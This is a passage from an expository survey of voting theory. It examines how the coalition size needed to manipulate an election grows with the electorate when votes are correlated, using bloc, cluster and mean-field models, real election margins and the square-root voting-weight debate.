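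3. For any such equation, the share of tallies that satisfy it is at most a constant divided by n. With two rankings there are n + 1 tallies, and at most one of them satisfies the equation. For more rankings, Slinko removes one ranking at a time and applies the bound to those that remain. Some ranking always has no more than the average number of voters. Removing that one leaves a fixed share of the electorate, so the bound for the remaining rankings is still of order 1/n.
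4. Adding up the bounds for all the possible differences gives an expression of the form Dk/n.

Under impartial culture, the chance of any one exact lead was at most of order 1/√n. Lowering that limit to order 1/n raises the coalition threshold from order √n to a share of the electorate. A coalition whose size k grows like n^p, with p below one, can change the result with probability at most of order n^(p − 1), which is 1/√n for a coalition of √n voters. Slinko concluded that an effective coalition has to include a fraction of society, explaining that close elections are rarer in a more homogeneous electorate.

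The actual chance of manipulation could be smaller than an upper bound. For single voters and three options, Slinko cites exact calculations by Favardin and colleagues. In a large electorate of n voters, one voter can manipulate with probability 25/(12n) under the Borda count and 5/(4n) under Copeland's rule. With a million voters, that is about 2.1 and 1.3 elections in a million. The Borda result is of the same order as the bound, and Slinko suggested the same would hold for larger coalitions. Plurality with three options supports his suggestion, since the chance of a lead below B is about 3.1B/n when B is a small share of n.

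Impartial anonymous culture also makes exact computation easier, because there are far fewer tallies than profiles. With three options and 150 voters, there are about 700 million tallies and more than 10¹¹⁶ profiles. In *Exact results on manipulability of positional voting rules*, Pritchard and Wilson enumerated tallies for electorates of up to 150 voters and used linear conditions to find the smallest manipulating coalition for each tally.

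The uniform distribution over tallies is unrealistic because it gives a landslide tally the same probability as a near tie. A small coalition's chance depends mainly on how often near ties occur, so a more realistic distribution changes only the constant in front of k/n, as long as the density near a tie is neither zero nor infinite. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* reports that one-vote margins become rarer as elections grow, except among the smallest US elections.

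### Coalitions of any size, and how they would coordinate

Manipulation by a large enough coalition is fairly common even when votes are correlated. Under impartial anonymous culture, which makes votes correlated, the share of three-option plurality tallies that some coalition can manipulate tends to 7/24, or 29 per cent. Slinko reports a limit of 3/16 for Copeland's rule and about one half for the Borda count. Under impartial culture, where votes are independent, some coalition can manipulate almost every large plurality election with three options. The share is lower when votes are correlated because the winner is often so far ahead that too few voters prefer a rival.

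Lepelley and Valognes (2003), in *Voting Rules, Manipulability and Social Homogeneity*, studied how this exposure changes as voters' preferences become more alike. They compared eight voting rules for elections with three options, under several assumptions about how likely each profile is. How the rules ranked by exposure could depend heavily on the degree of homogeneity, so a comparison under impartial culture may not hold for a correlated electorate. However, they found that instant-runoff voting, which they call the Hare method, was the least exposed to manipulation by coalitions at every degree of homogeneity. Durand's results for Perturbed Culture also favour this rule, although in his model agreement always forms around one reference ranking.

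A coalition that must include a fixed share of the electorate is also much harder to organise than one of √n voters. *The Probability of Safe Manipulation*, by Wilson and Reyhani, examines a model by Slinko and White in which a leader announces an insincere ballot, and voters with the same true ranking as the leader decide whether to cast it. Nobody knows how many will follow. The manipulation is "safe" if some number of followers would improve the result for voters with that ranking and no number would make it worse for them.

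An unsafe manipulation can backfire if it has too few or too many followers. Wilson and Reyhani give an example with five options in which option 1 wins under sincere voting. The followers rank the options 5-3-1-2-4 and consider voting 3-5-2-4-1. If one voter switches, option 2 wins, which they like less than option 1. If two switch, option 3 wins, which they prefer to option 1. If three switch, option 4 wins, which is their last choice.

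For three options under impartial anonymous culture, they calculated these limits for large electorates:

| Rule | Tallies open to some coalition | Tallies open to safe manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Borda | 50.2% | 34.7% |
| Veto | 52.5% | 22.2% |

Under plurality, every manipulation in this table can be safe, because the voters needed for the smallest coalition rank the winner last, so no other result could be worse for them. Under veto, the only voters who can manipulate rank the winner second, so they may help elect their last choice by mistake. Plurality therefore loses its advantage over veto if voters cannot communicate.

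### An apparent counterexample from Walsh's experiments

In some simulations of instant-runoff voting, the square-root threshold appears to hold even when votes are strongly correlated. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, drew some electorates from an urn with r = m!, which gives the second voter about an even chance of copying the first. In another part of the study, a coalition of about √n voters could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time. That chance rose smoothly with coalition size, and no more steeply in larger electorates.

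The two findings may not come from the same votes. Walsh's graphs of urn elections are for a single manipulator, and his graphs for coalitions do not show how the other votes were generated. Mossel and colleagues say his experiments used several distributions, including i.i.d. votes.

The success rate suggests that the coalition faced uncorrelated votes. The experiment had as many candidates as voters outside the coalition. For example, with 128 such voters, there are 128 candidates, and a coalition of about √128 has 11 members. In an urn with r = m!, the second voter draws a new random ranking with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. Voters who don't draw a new ranking copy an earlier voter. In about 61 per cent of such electorates, at least 70 of the 128 voters end up with the same ranking. They are a majority of the 139 people voting, so their favourite wins regardless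 of what the coalition does, and a random candidate has only a 1 in 128 chance of being that favourite. The coalition therefore cannot succeed in more than about 40 per cent of elections. Its actual rate would probably be much lower, because it would also lose many elections in which no ranking has a majority.

The electorates were also small. Walsh varied the number of voters in powers of two from 1 to 128 and tested 1,000 elections at each setting. In the largest electorate, √n is 9 per cent of the voters, a substantial share. As the electorate grows from 32 to 128 voters, a coalition of √n voters doubles in size, while a coalition with a fixed share of the votes quadruples. A thousand elections per setting could be enough to detect that difference if only the number of voters changed. In the coalition experiment, however, the number of candidates grew too, so the results don't show whether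 the threshold grows as √n or in proportion to n when the number of candidates is fixed.

Weaker correlation would also be hard to detect in electorates of this size. With ρ = 0.01, the variance factor is only 2.3 for 128 voters, compared with about 10,000 for a million. An experiment with a fixed number of options and electorates ranging from a hundred to tens of thousands of voters would distinguish the two thresholds much more clearly.

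## Polarized and clustered electorates

Many electorates consist of camps, towns or workplaces whose members think alike, and opinion can shift in one group but not in another. Such groups can make a small coalition far more effective or practically useless, depending on what determines the groups' sizes and whether their leanings change between elections.

### Two blocs in the 45–45–10 contest

In the 45–45–10 contest, 900,000 voters choose between a and b, and so far each has been equally likely to choose either. Suppose instead that they form two partisan blocs, one for a and one for b, and that each voter chooses their bloc's candidate with probability 0.99. The 100,000 supporters of c are the same as before.

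If each bloc has exactly 450,000 members, about 4,500 people from each bloc vote for the other side. The lead is twice the difference between the two numbers of defectors. Each number has a standard deviation of about 67, so the lead has a standard deviation of about 189 votes, a fifth of its value in the original contest. A coalition of 100 succeeds in about 40 per cent of elections, compared with 8.4 per cent before. A voter who chooses a with probability p adds 4p(1 − p) to the variance of the lead, so partisans, whose p is close to 0 or 1, add very little.

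The coalition needed still grows like √n, but this advantage depends on the blocs being almost exactly equal. With 450,500 members in one bloc and 449,500 in the other, the expected lead is 980 votes, more than five standard deviations from zero. A coalition of 100 then succeeds less than twice in a million elections.

Now suppose that each voter joins a bloc by tossing a fair coin. Each then votes for a or b with equal probability, independently of everyone else, so this is ordinary i.i.d. voting. The variance of the lead is again 900,000, of which differences in bloc size account for 864,360 and defectors for 35,640. A coalition of 100 again has an 8.4 per cent chance of being able to change the result, however loyal the partisans are.

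Blocs can also grow and shrink as a whole. Suppose an event before the vote leaves about 70 per cent of the 900,000 voters in one camp, and either camp is equally likely to be the larger. Option a's share of these voters then has two peaks, at 30 and 70 per cent. If each peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points, an even split is four standard deviations from both. By the formula for near ties, a small coalition's chance depends on the density at an even split, which is about 0.0027 here, compared with 8 for a single such peak at 50 per cent.

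| How the blocs get their sizes | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance for 100 voters | Chance for 1,000 voters | Growth of the coalition threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 189 | 40% | almost 100% | √n |
| Voter by voter | 949 | 8.4% | 71% | √n |
| By a joint swing | 371,000 | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | n |

With the joint swing, even all 50,000 available recruits would succeed in only about 0.03 per cent of elections. Under a single bell curve with the same overall variance, 1,000 voters would succeed in about 0.2 per cent, roughly 700 times as often as the same number would with the joint swing. The correlation between voters is about 0.17 in both cases, so correlation alone doesn't determine the coalition's chance of success.

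The distance between the peaks matters a great deal:

| Peaks of a's share among a-or-b voters | Chance for 1,000 voters |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 45% and 55% | 0.5% |
| 40% and 60% | 0.12% |
| 35% and 65% | 0.01% |
| 30% and 70% | 0.0003% |

The last two rows depend on the far tails of the bell curve, where the model is least reliable. If a's share in one election in a hundred were instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 per cent, regardless of the two camps, those elections alone would give the coalition a chance of about 0.001 per cent, more than three times the last figure.

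### Blocs with reversed rankings

*Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "antagonism" for an election in which half of the voters rank all the options in one order and the other half rank them in the reverse order. The two halves disagree about every pair of options, so every head-to-head contest is a tie.

The usual measure of agreement takes the gap between the two sides in each head-to-head contest, as a share of the electorate, and averages it over all pairs of options. It is zero both for antagonism and when every ranking is equally common, as in the expected profile of impartial culture. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore propose a separate index of polarization. It measures how much the number of swaps needed to turn every vote into one common ranking falls if each vote may instead be turned into the nearer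 of two rankings. The index is 1 for antagonism and 0.232 for eight options with all rankings equally common.

An electorate can have a high polarization index even when no contest is close. If two blocs with opposite rankings contain 60 and 40 per cent of the voters, the index is 0.8, but the larger bloc wins every head-to-head contest by 20 percentage points. The agreement index, at 0.2, reflects that gap.

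Options that tie in every head-to-head contest can still have a clear winner under some voting rules. Suppose half of the voters rank the options a-c-b and half rank them b-c-a. All three options tie head-to-head and under the Borda count. Under plurality, a and b tie and c gets no votes. Under veto, c wins by a landslide because nobody votes against it, so no small group can change the result.

#### Mixtures of Mallows models

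A mixture of Mallows models allows disagreement within each bloc. Each voter joins a bloc at random, with fixed probabilities, and then draws a ranking from a Mallows model with that bloc's central ranking and dispersion φ. Lu and colleagues point out that such a mixture can describe any distribution of rankings accurately if it has enough blocs. Voters join blocs independently, so the mixture is still an i.i.d. model, and its expected shares determine the coalition threshold.

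Suppose two blocs have equal weight, the same φ and central rankings that are the reverse of each other. A ranking that disagrees with one central ranking on d of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of options disagrees with the other on the remaining m(m − 1)/2 − d. Reversing the ranking swaps these two counts, so every ranking is exactly as likely as its reverse. A randomly drawn voter is therefore equally likely to prefer either option in any pair, and all head-to-head contests tie in expectation.

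In a single Mallows model with φ = 0.5, voters agree so strongly that no coalition can manipulate a plurality vote. Adding a second bloc changes this. With centres a-c-b and b-c-a and a million voters, the results depend on the share of voters in a's bloc:

| Voters in a's bloc | Expected shares of a, b and c | Typical coalition needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35.7%, 35.7%, 28.6% | about 570 |
| 51% | 36.1%, 35.3%, 28.6% | about 8,600 |
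| 60% | 40.0%, 31.4%, 28.6% | about 86,000 |
| 70% | 44.3%, 27.1%, 28.6% | none large enough |
| 100% | 57.1%, 14.3%, 28.6% | none large enough |

Agreement among voters protects the winner only if it gives one option a lead across the whole electorate. When the electorate is divided into two equal halves, voters agree with their neighbours as much as they would in a united electorate, but a coalition of 1,000 still succeeds in about 76 per cent of elections.

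Instant-runoff voting also loses some of its protection. Durand showed that when agreement forms around one ranking, very little of it is needed to make the method safe from coalitions of any size. In the evenly divided mixture, c is eliminated first, and a and b reach the final round. If a wins but a narrow majority prefers c to a, about 36,000 supporters of b can change the result by ranking c first. This eliminates b instead of c, and c then beats a. Under the normal approximation, such an opportunity arises in about 36 per cent of elections. The coalition is about 60 times as large as the typical one under plurality, and it grows in proportion to n.

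### Clusters of like-minded voters

Voters can also belong to many small groups. Shah and Sodomka argue that it is unrealistic to assume independent votes when a social network connects the voters, because people influence the votes of those they know.

Divide n voters into groups of s people each. Let ρ be the correlation between the votes of two people in the same group, and assume that different groups are independent. The variance of the lead follows as it did for a shared swing, except that ρ now counts only for the n(s − 1) ordered pairs of voters who share a group. It is

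n[1 + (s − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. If it is 90, a vote by n people has the same relative variation as a vote by n/90 independent people.

Suppose the 900,000 a-or-b voters live in 1,000 towns of 900 voters each, and ρ is 0.1. Two voters from the same town then agree 55 per cent of the time, rather than the 50 per cent expected if they voted independently. This multiplies the variance of the lead by 1 + 899 × 0.1, or 90.9, and so raises its standard deviation from 949 to about 9,045 votes. A coalition of 1,000 succeeds in about 8.8 per cent of elections, compared with 71 per cent when voters are independent.

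The same ρ has very different effects in groups of different sizes:

| Voters per group | Variance factor | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance for 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 949 | 71% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1,040 | 66% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1,310 | 56% |
| 100 | 10.9 | 3,130 | 25% |
| 900 | 90.9 | 9,045 | 8.8% |
| 90,000 | 9,001 | 90,000 | 0.9% |

The last row assumes that the ten groups' combined lead roughly follows a bell curve. At this level of correlation, clustering by family has little effect, but clustering by region has a very large one.

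When groups differ in size, the largest ones contribute most to the variance of the vote. Suppose 810,000 of the voters are independent and the other 90,000 form one group with ρ = 0.1. That group alone raises the standard deviation to about 28,500 votes and lowers the coalition's chance to around 2.8 per cent.

#### How the threshold grows

How the coalition must grow with the electorate depends on what happens to the groups:

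| Size of the groups as n grows | Order of the coalition threshold | Increase when n grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | √n | 10 times |
| Grows like n^γ, with γ between 0 and 1 | n^((1 + γ)/2) | 32 times for γ = ½ |
| A fixed share of n | n | 100 times |

These results assume that ρ stays fixed and that expected support is balanced. If the electorate grows by adding more families, the threshold is still of order √n, with a larger constant. If towns grow along with the country, the threshold can have an order between √n and n. For example, groups of size order n^0.4 give a threshold of order n^0.7. Xia ruled out such intermediate orders for i.i.d. votes from a fixed distribution, but here the correlations between voters change as the electorate grows.

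Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) show in *The mathematics and statistics of voting power* that the standard deviation of the average vote falls like 1/√n if everyone votes by tossing a coin, but that more general models produce other power laws and even a dependence on the logarithm of n.

#### Fixed leanings are different from correlated votes

People in the same town can vote alike without increasing the variance of the lead. Suppose 500 towns always lean towards a, with each of their a-or-b voters choosing a with probability 0.66, and the other 500 lean equally strongly towards b. Two people from the same town agree about 55 per cent of the time. Because the leanings cancel in every election, the standard deviation of the lead is about 900 votes, slightly less than if no town leaned either way. It rises to around 9,000 if each town's leaning is redrawn at random for each election.

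One survey of the electorate cannot distinguish these two cases, because both would show towns with strong and differing opinions, even though the coalition's chance of success would be 73 per cent in one and 8.8 per cent in the other. The ρ in the variance formula measures how much voters' departures from their expected votes move together, so estimating it requires data from several elections or a model of what might change before the next one.

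### Correlation that fades with distance

Groups need not have sharp borders. Baharad and Neeman (2002), in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, placed voters in a sequence and let the correlation between two voters fade as the distance between them grows. They made three assumptions:

- Every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking.
- The sequence is ergodic, which means that averages over a long stretch of voters settle at the same values every time.
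- Correlations fade quickly enough for their sum over all distances to be finite.

They proved that under every scoring rule, the probability that a coalition of fixed size can manipulate the result falls at least as fast as 1/√n. Their proof adds up each voter's difference in score between two options. By a central limit theorem for dependent variables, the total is still approximately normal, with a variance proportional to n. Correlation changes only the constant of proportionality, which is the variance of one voter's score difference plus twice the sum of its covariances with those of all later voters.

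In a simple case, each a-or-b voter copies the previous one with probability ½ and otherwise tosses a coin. Neighbours then have a correlation of ½, voters two places apart have ¼, and so on, so the variance factor is 1 + 2(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 3. In the 45–45–10 contest, the standard deviation of the lead rises to about 1,640 votes, and 1,000 manipulators succeed in 46 per cent of elections. Although half of the voters copy someone, the threshold still grows with the size of the electorate at the same rate as when voters are independent.

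Baharad and Neeman calculated probabilities only for independent votes. Under the Borda count with three options, they put one voter's chance of manipulating at 16.5 per cent with ten other voters and 7.9 per cent with 50. These figures illustrate how quickly the chance falls, but they don't test their result for correlated votes.

Their theorem also covers less than they hoped, because an urn with extra copies is not ergodic. They suspected that urn models are ergodic but could not verify it. The long-run share of each ranking in such an urn is itself random, and the correlations between voters do not fade. The first voter is as strongly correlated with the millionth as with the second.

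#### When imitation creates a swing

If voters imitate each other strongly enough, local influence can make many of them swing together. In the mean-field model, which comes from physics, each voter responds to the average of all the others with strength β. If the others split 51 to 49, a voter leans towards the larger side by 51 to 49 when β is 1, and by 50.5 to 49.5 when β is ½.

When β is below one, each response is weaker than the lean that caused it, and the variance of the lead is about 1/(1 − β) times its value for independent votes. The threshold is therefore still of order √n. At β = 0.9, the standard deviation in the contest is about 3,000 votes, and a coalition of 1,000 succeeds in about a quarter of elections. When β is above one, a small lean reinforces itself until the electorate settles at one of two lopsided splits, and near ties become exponentially rare. A β of only 1.06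 produces splits close to 70–30.

The same transition appears in the problem of choosing voting weights for council delegates who represent groups of different sizes. A delegate's fair weight depends on how large a majority, and therefore how large a lead, typically forms within the group. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System* (2021) gives the best weights for a mean-field model with several groups. When interaction is weak, each weight is a constant plus a term proportional to the square root of the group's population. When interaction is strong and all groups influence one another positively, any weights are optimal.

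Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2017), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, also derive square-root weights for i.i.d. preferences, but they call the finding fragile because it does not hold under polarization. Kaniovski (2007) offers a modified square-root rule that depends on a group's size and homogeneity. These results rest on the same distinction between majorities of order √n and majorities proportional to n, although none of them concerns manipulation.

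### An adversary who alters a share of the votes

Each of these models assumes a particular form of correlation. Xia also considered the worst case, using an adversary to represent unspecified correlation. Voters first draw their rankings independently, possibly from different distributions. The adversary then sees all the votes and may change up to a share ψ of them to produce a profile that a coalition of B voters can manipulate.

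For any fixed ψ above zero and any B up to a constant multiple of √n, Xia proved that the probability of success in a large electorate takes one of three forms:

- It is zero if no profile of that size allows the manipulation.
- It is exponentially small if the adversary cannot bring any average electorate in the model to the relevant tie by altering a share ψ of the votes.
- Otherwise it is at least some positive constant, even for the smallest coalitions.

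The gradual rise in proportion to B/√n disappears. The random variation is only of order √n, so an adversary who controls a fixed share of the votes can cancel it and leave a near tie for the coalition to decide.

With expected shares of 45.5, 44.5 and 10 per cent, the margin of victory is about 0.5 per cent of the electorate, so an adversary who can alter 1 per cent of the ballots can nearly always produce a near tie. With shares of 49, 41 and 10 per cent, the margin is about 4 per cent, and an adversary who can alter only a smaller share than that has an exponentially small probability of producing a near tie.

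This guarantee covers the worst that correlation could do, so we can infer little from it about typical correlation. A shared swing can also move tens of thousands of votes, but it usually produces a wide lead, whereas the adversary always moves votes towards a tie. The theorem is most useful in its exponentially small case, where it shows that no pattern of alterations up to the share ψ is likely to help a small coalition.

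### Who is in the coalition

A like-minded cluster is easier to organise than a large group of strangers because its members know one another and want the same result. But changing their votes may not help them get it.

Suppose that a and b are balanced, votes are independent, and a group of 1,000 acts only on its members' own preferences:

| Members of the group | Elections in which it can succeed |
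|---|---|
| Picked after the votes are known | 71% |
| Supporters of c, half with a second and half with b second | 40% |
| Supporters of c who all rank b second | 35% |
| Chosen at random from the electorate | 4% |
| Supporters of a | 0 |

The group whose members all rank c first and b second can overturn a lead of up to 1,000 votes, but only when a is ahead. If b is ahead, its members have no reason to change the result, because c cannot win. In the group with mixed second choices, 500 members always prefer the trailing option and can help overturn the lead, whether a or b is ahead. This group succeeds slightly more often overall, because narrow leads are more common than wide ones.

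The proof by Mossel and colleagues that a large enough given coalition can elect any option avoids this problem by relying on independent voting to supply enough members with every ranking. A thousand independent voters include about 50 who rank c first and b second, with a standard deviation of 7. If membership in this category has a correlation of 0.1 between any two voters in the group, the average is still 50 but the standard deviation is about 69. Since the number cannot fall below zero, many such groups have hardly any useful members and a few have well over a hundred. The proof fails altogether for a group where everyone holds the same ranking.

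The voting rule determines which kind of cluster has votes that a manipulating coalition can use. In the earlier example, two blocs rank the options a-c-b and b-c-a. If a's bloc has 500,500 members and b's has 499,500, a wins under plurality by 1,000 votes, and the margin of victory is only about 500. Yet no coalition can manipulate the result, because everyone who prefers b to a already votes for b, and b's bloc is too small to elect c.

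Under the Borda count, a leads c by 1,000 points. Each member of b's bloc who submits c-b-a instead of b-c-a gives c one more point and leaves a's score unchanged. A coalition of 1,001 members can therefore elect c, whom they all prefer to a. The bloc has half a million voters with identical preferences, more than enough to form this coalition.

Members must also realise that their sincere votes will fail. In *Correlated Voting*, Mandal and Parkes studied voters who expect other people's rankings to resemble their own. Such a voter expects the options she prefers to finish ahead by a margin proportional to n. Under any scoring rule, the probability she assigns to being able to gain by misreporting falls exponentially with the number of voters. *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs* shows that under plurality, sincere voting is the best choice for a large class of such beliefs.

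These results describe what voters believe, and Mandal and Parkes do not require one voter's beliefs to be consistent with another's. In a polarized electorate, members of both blocs may believe that their own bloc is the majority. Members of b's bloc would then see no reason to abandon b, even when 1,001 of them could have elected c.

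## What real election margins say about the models

Independent balanced votes and shared swings lead to different coalition thresholds because they produce different margins of victory, which are publicly recorded in real elections. If n voters each choose between two options by tossing a fair coin, the winner leads by about 0.8/√n of the vote on average. If a shared swing moves one option's share by a typical five percentage points around one half, the average lead is about eight points in an electorate of any size.

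| Voters | Average lead, independent balanced votes | Average lead, shared swing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1 million | 0.08% | 8% |
| 100 million | 0.008% | 8% |

### The test and its pitfalls

We test the models by fitting the percentage margin to a curve proportional to n^α across many elections of different sizes. Independent balanced votes give α = −0.5, a shared swing gives α = 0, and clusters that grow more slowly than the electorate give a value in between. The lead in votes is the percentage margin times n, so it grows like n^(1 + α). The coalition threshold grows at the same rate as long as the distribution of margins keeps its shape.

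A fixed advantage for one option also gives an exponent of 0. We can therefore use the test to distinguish a threshold of order √n from one of order n, but not to determine whether a threshold of order n comes from a fixed advantage or a swing.

Ideally we would add voters to one electorate and hold everything else constant. In practice researchers compare different districts, states or countries, which differ in more than size:

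- **Safe districts.** Suppose voters are independent but each district has its own lasting lean, perhaps because a party drew the boundaries that way. The leans then account for most of the margin at every size, and the exponent is close to 0 without any swing.
- **Candidates.** Larger constituencies may attract stronger challengers, which narrows margins and pushes the exponent below 0. Gerring, Palmer and colleagues (2015), in *Demography and Democracy*, found more contestation in larger districts and put this down partly to a mechanical effect of size and partly to other features of such constituencies. Their archive covers 88 countries and 79,658 districts.
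- **Turnout.** Researchers usually count votes cast, and some economic theories hold that close races bring more people to the polls. Close elections would then look larger than they otherwise would, which also pushes the exponent down.

### American and European elections

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi ran this test on the presidential vote in each US state from 1960 to 2000 in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). Their best-fitting exponent was −0.16. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If California behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its percentage margins would typically be 16 per cent as large as Vermont's, compared with 56 per cent under the fitted exponent.

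Gelman and colleagues repeated the test on elections to US state legislatures, the US House (1896–1992) and the US Senate (1988–96), and on European national elections (1950–98). They left out races in which the loser had less than 10 per cent of the vote. Every fitted exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and they suggest about −0.1 as a rough summary.

To see what the square-root pattern would look like in real data, they shifted each year's presidential votes in all 435 congressional districts so that the national result was a tie, then randomly grouped the districts into artificial states. The exponent for these states was −0.494.

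The shuffle shows that districts in the same state vote alike, but not why, because it breaks up both swings and lasting differences between states, such as Utah's Republican lean. An exponent near −0.5 requires only the districts to be independent, not the individual voters. For example, if district results vary by ten percentage points, an artificial state of four districts and a million voters has a typical lead of about 100,000 votes, compared with about 1,000 if each voter tossed a coin.

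Forecast errors are better evidence of swings than raw margins, because forecasts already account for how each state leans. Gelman and colleagues describe a presidential election forecasting model with state-level errors of about 3.5 percentage points. If voters were independent and the forecaster knew each state's lean exactly, the error in a state with a million voters would be about 0.05 points. The forecast uncertainty was also not much smaller in large states than in small ones.

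With an error of 3.5 points around an even split, 1,000 manipulators in the 45–45–10 contest would have a 1.3 per cent chance of success, compared with 71 per cent under independent voting. Some of the error comes from what forecasters didn't know two months before the vote, so an organiser with good late polls would face less uncertainty.

#### Elections decided by one vote

In *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Casey Mulligan and Charles Hunter counted the votes that went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. These made up one in 89,000 votes in US congressional elections and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections.

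Under independent balanced voting, the proportion would be about 0.8/√n. For it to be as low as 1 in 89,000, every congressional race would need about five billion voters, and state legislative races would need about 140 million each to match their figure. Independent balanced voting therefore describes these elections very poorly, although safe seats could account for much of the discrepancy without any swing. Recounts can also change a one-vote margin, and exact ties are so rare that a few more or fewer would noticeably change the estimates.

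### Later evidence from other countries

Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2024), in *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*, proposed a model with no adjustable parameters. In every constituency, each of three candidates receives a random weight between zero and one. Voters then choose independently, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This is a form of uncertain vote share, drawn afresh for each constituency. When turnout is large, the margin as a share of turnout, μ, has the density

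(1 − μ)(5 + 7μ) / [(1 + μ)²(1 + 2μ)²].

The average margin is about 20 per cent of turnout, however many people vote. The density of the margin, as a share of turnout, is 5 at zero, so with a million voters the winner leads by less than 1,000 votes in about 0.5 per cent of elections. Under impartial culture with three options, the lead is that small in 89 per cent of elections.

Pal and colleagues compared this distribution with data from 34 countries. It fitted well in all of them except Belarus and Ethiopia, where they suspect electoral malpractice. But they first divided each country's margins by their average, so the comparison tests the shape of the distribution and provides little evidence about scaling. Even if margins in one country were a tenth as large as in another, the two rescaled curves could be identical.

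The shape does carry some information. In electorates of equal size, impartial culture, with three evenly matched options and independent voters, would give a rescaled density of about 0.72 at zero, whereas the model gives 1.0. Near ties are therefore more common relative to the average margin than impartial culture implies, though far rarer in absolute terms.

*Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics* (Pal, Kumar and Santhanam, 2025) applied the same approach to India, where electoral units range from polling booths with about a thousand voters to parliamentary constituencies with about a million. The ratio of margin to turnout, rescaled by its average, followed the same curve at every level. The margin itself, rescaled the same way, followed a single curve in India but not in the United States.

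For the Indian elections, Pal and colleagues also calculated an effective number of candidates, which is one divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. Its average rounded to two for polling booths and three for constituencies, so votes were more lopsided locally, as we would expect if some local differences cancel out in a larger unit. In their model, moving from two candidates to three lowers the average margin from 39 to 20 per cent. Over a thousandfold increase in size, that drop corresponds to an exponent of about −0.1. This matches the American estimate, but it comes from the model's average margins, not measured ones.

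#### A possible change at a million voters

Other data suggest that margins depend more on the size of the electorate among small countries. Devauchelle, Szymczak and Nowakowski (2024), in *Dislike of general opinion makes for tight elections*, collected 168 two-way elections in 31 countries since 1990. Countries with fewer than about a million voters tended to have large margins, while larger countries typically had margins of about seven percentage points.

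Seven points is still far more than coin tosses would produce. In the 2020 Polish presidential election, one of the examples Devauchelle and colleagues give, the winner took 51.0 per cent. With the 16.4 million voters they report, that is a lead of about 330,000 votes, roughly 80 times the standard deviation expected if each voter had independently tossed a fair coin. The two candidates' supporters were also concentrated in different halves of the country, which the researchers take as a rebuttal of the coin-toss hypothesis.

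They explain the change with a model in which voters tend to agree with their neighbours but mildly oppose whichever side leads in the polls. Dividing the country into two camps creates disagreement along the border, which grows like √n, while the effect of the polls grows like n. Small electorates therefore settle on a consensus, and large ones split evenly.

The seven points are hard to explain with this model. Once an electorate has split, the model's percentage margins shrink as 1/√n if its parameters stay fixed. With the values estimated from Polish polls, the typical margin for 16.4 million voters would be about 0.8 points. Devauchelle and colleagues call their estimates preliminary because the dataset is small and the model treats all voters as identical. The pattern in the margins may well hold even if this explanation for it is wrong.

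### The square-root law for voting weights

A long-running dispute about voting weights in international councils depends on the same exponent. In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed making each country's weight in an international assembly proportional to the square root of its population. Under independent balanced voting, a citizen's chance of deciding the vote of a country with population n is proportional to 1/√n. Square-root weights make up for this, giving citizens of large and small countries equal influence on the final decision.

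Matching each delegate's weight to the typical lead at home, as in the mean-field model, gives the same weights when voters are independent. Either way, the weight is proportional to the typical lead, which is also what determines the size of coalition needed. For a country with 100 times as many voters as another, the exponents give:

| Exponent α | Percentage margin, compared with the smaller country | Growth in the lead, the coalition and the weight |
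|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (independent voting) | 10% | 10 times |
| −0.16 (US states) | 48% | 48 times |
| −0.1 (rough summary) | 63% | 63 times |
| 0 (shared swing) | 100% | 100 times |

Penrose therefore recommended that a nation of 400 million have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million. Others used the same reasoning to argue that the US Electoral College favours large states. More recently, Słomczyński and Życzkowski proposed the Jagiellonian Compromise, which combines square-root weights with a particular quota for passing a motion. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) discusses their proposal.

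Gelman and colleagues reply that the recommendation wrongly assumes that large elections are much closer than small ones. They conclude that weights proportional to population are basically fair. In US presidential elections from 1952 to 1992, the estimated chance that one vote would decide the outcome also varied little with the size of the voter's state. Voters in the smallest states had slightly more influence, because every state has at least three electoral votes. Gelman and colleagues mention weights proportional to the 0.9th power of population, which would fit an exponent of −0.1, but hesitate to recommend them because the proportional rule is simpler.

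Supporters of the square-root law have conceded that real votes are correlated. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) notes that if everyone in a state voted the same way, one citizen's influence would be proportional to 1/n, but it still uses the law. Supporters defend the law on the grounds that a constitution should not depend on how people happen to vote. Dennis Leech, whom Gelman and colleagues quote, argues that each voter has a right to choose either option, so every combination of votes should count equally.

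Gelman and colleagues accept that weights should ignore passing political patterns, but they object that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. In a shared-swing model, every voter has the same role, yet one-sided results are far more common than under coin tossing. Independence is therefore an extra claim about how voters behave, which needs evidence.

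*Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) similarly reports that proportional weights soon perform better than square-root weights once preferences within constituencies are positively correlated. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* and *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) also derive weights that depend on the correlation.

Leech's defence is somewhat persuasive for a rule meant to last for centuries among countries whose politics nobody can foresee. But it does not support the claim that about √n voters can manipulate a large election, because that claim is a prediction about actual votes.

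### Models that resemble real rankings

Margins describe only the leading options. Other researchers have studied which models reproduce whole sets of rankings, and each comparison tests a different feature of the data.

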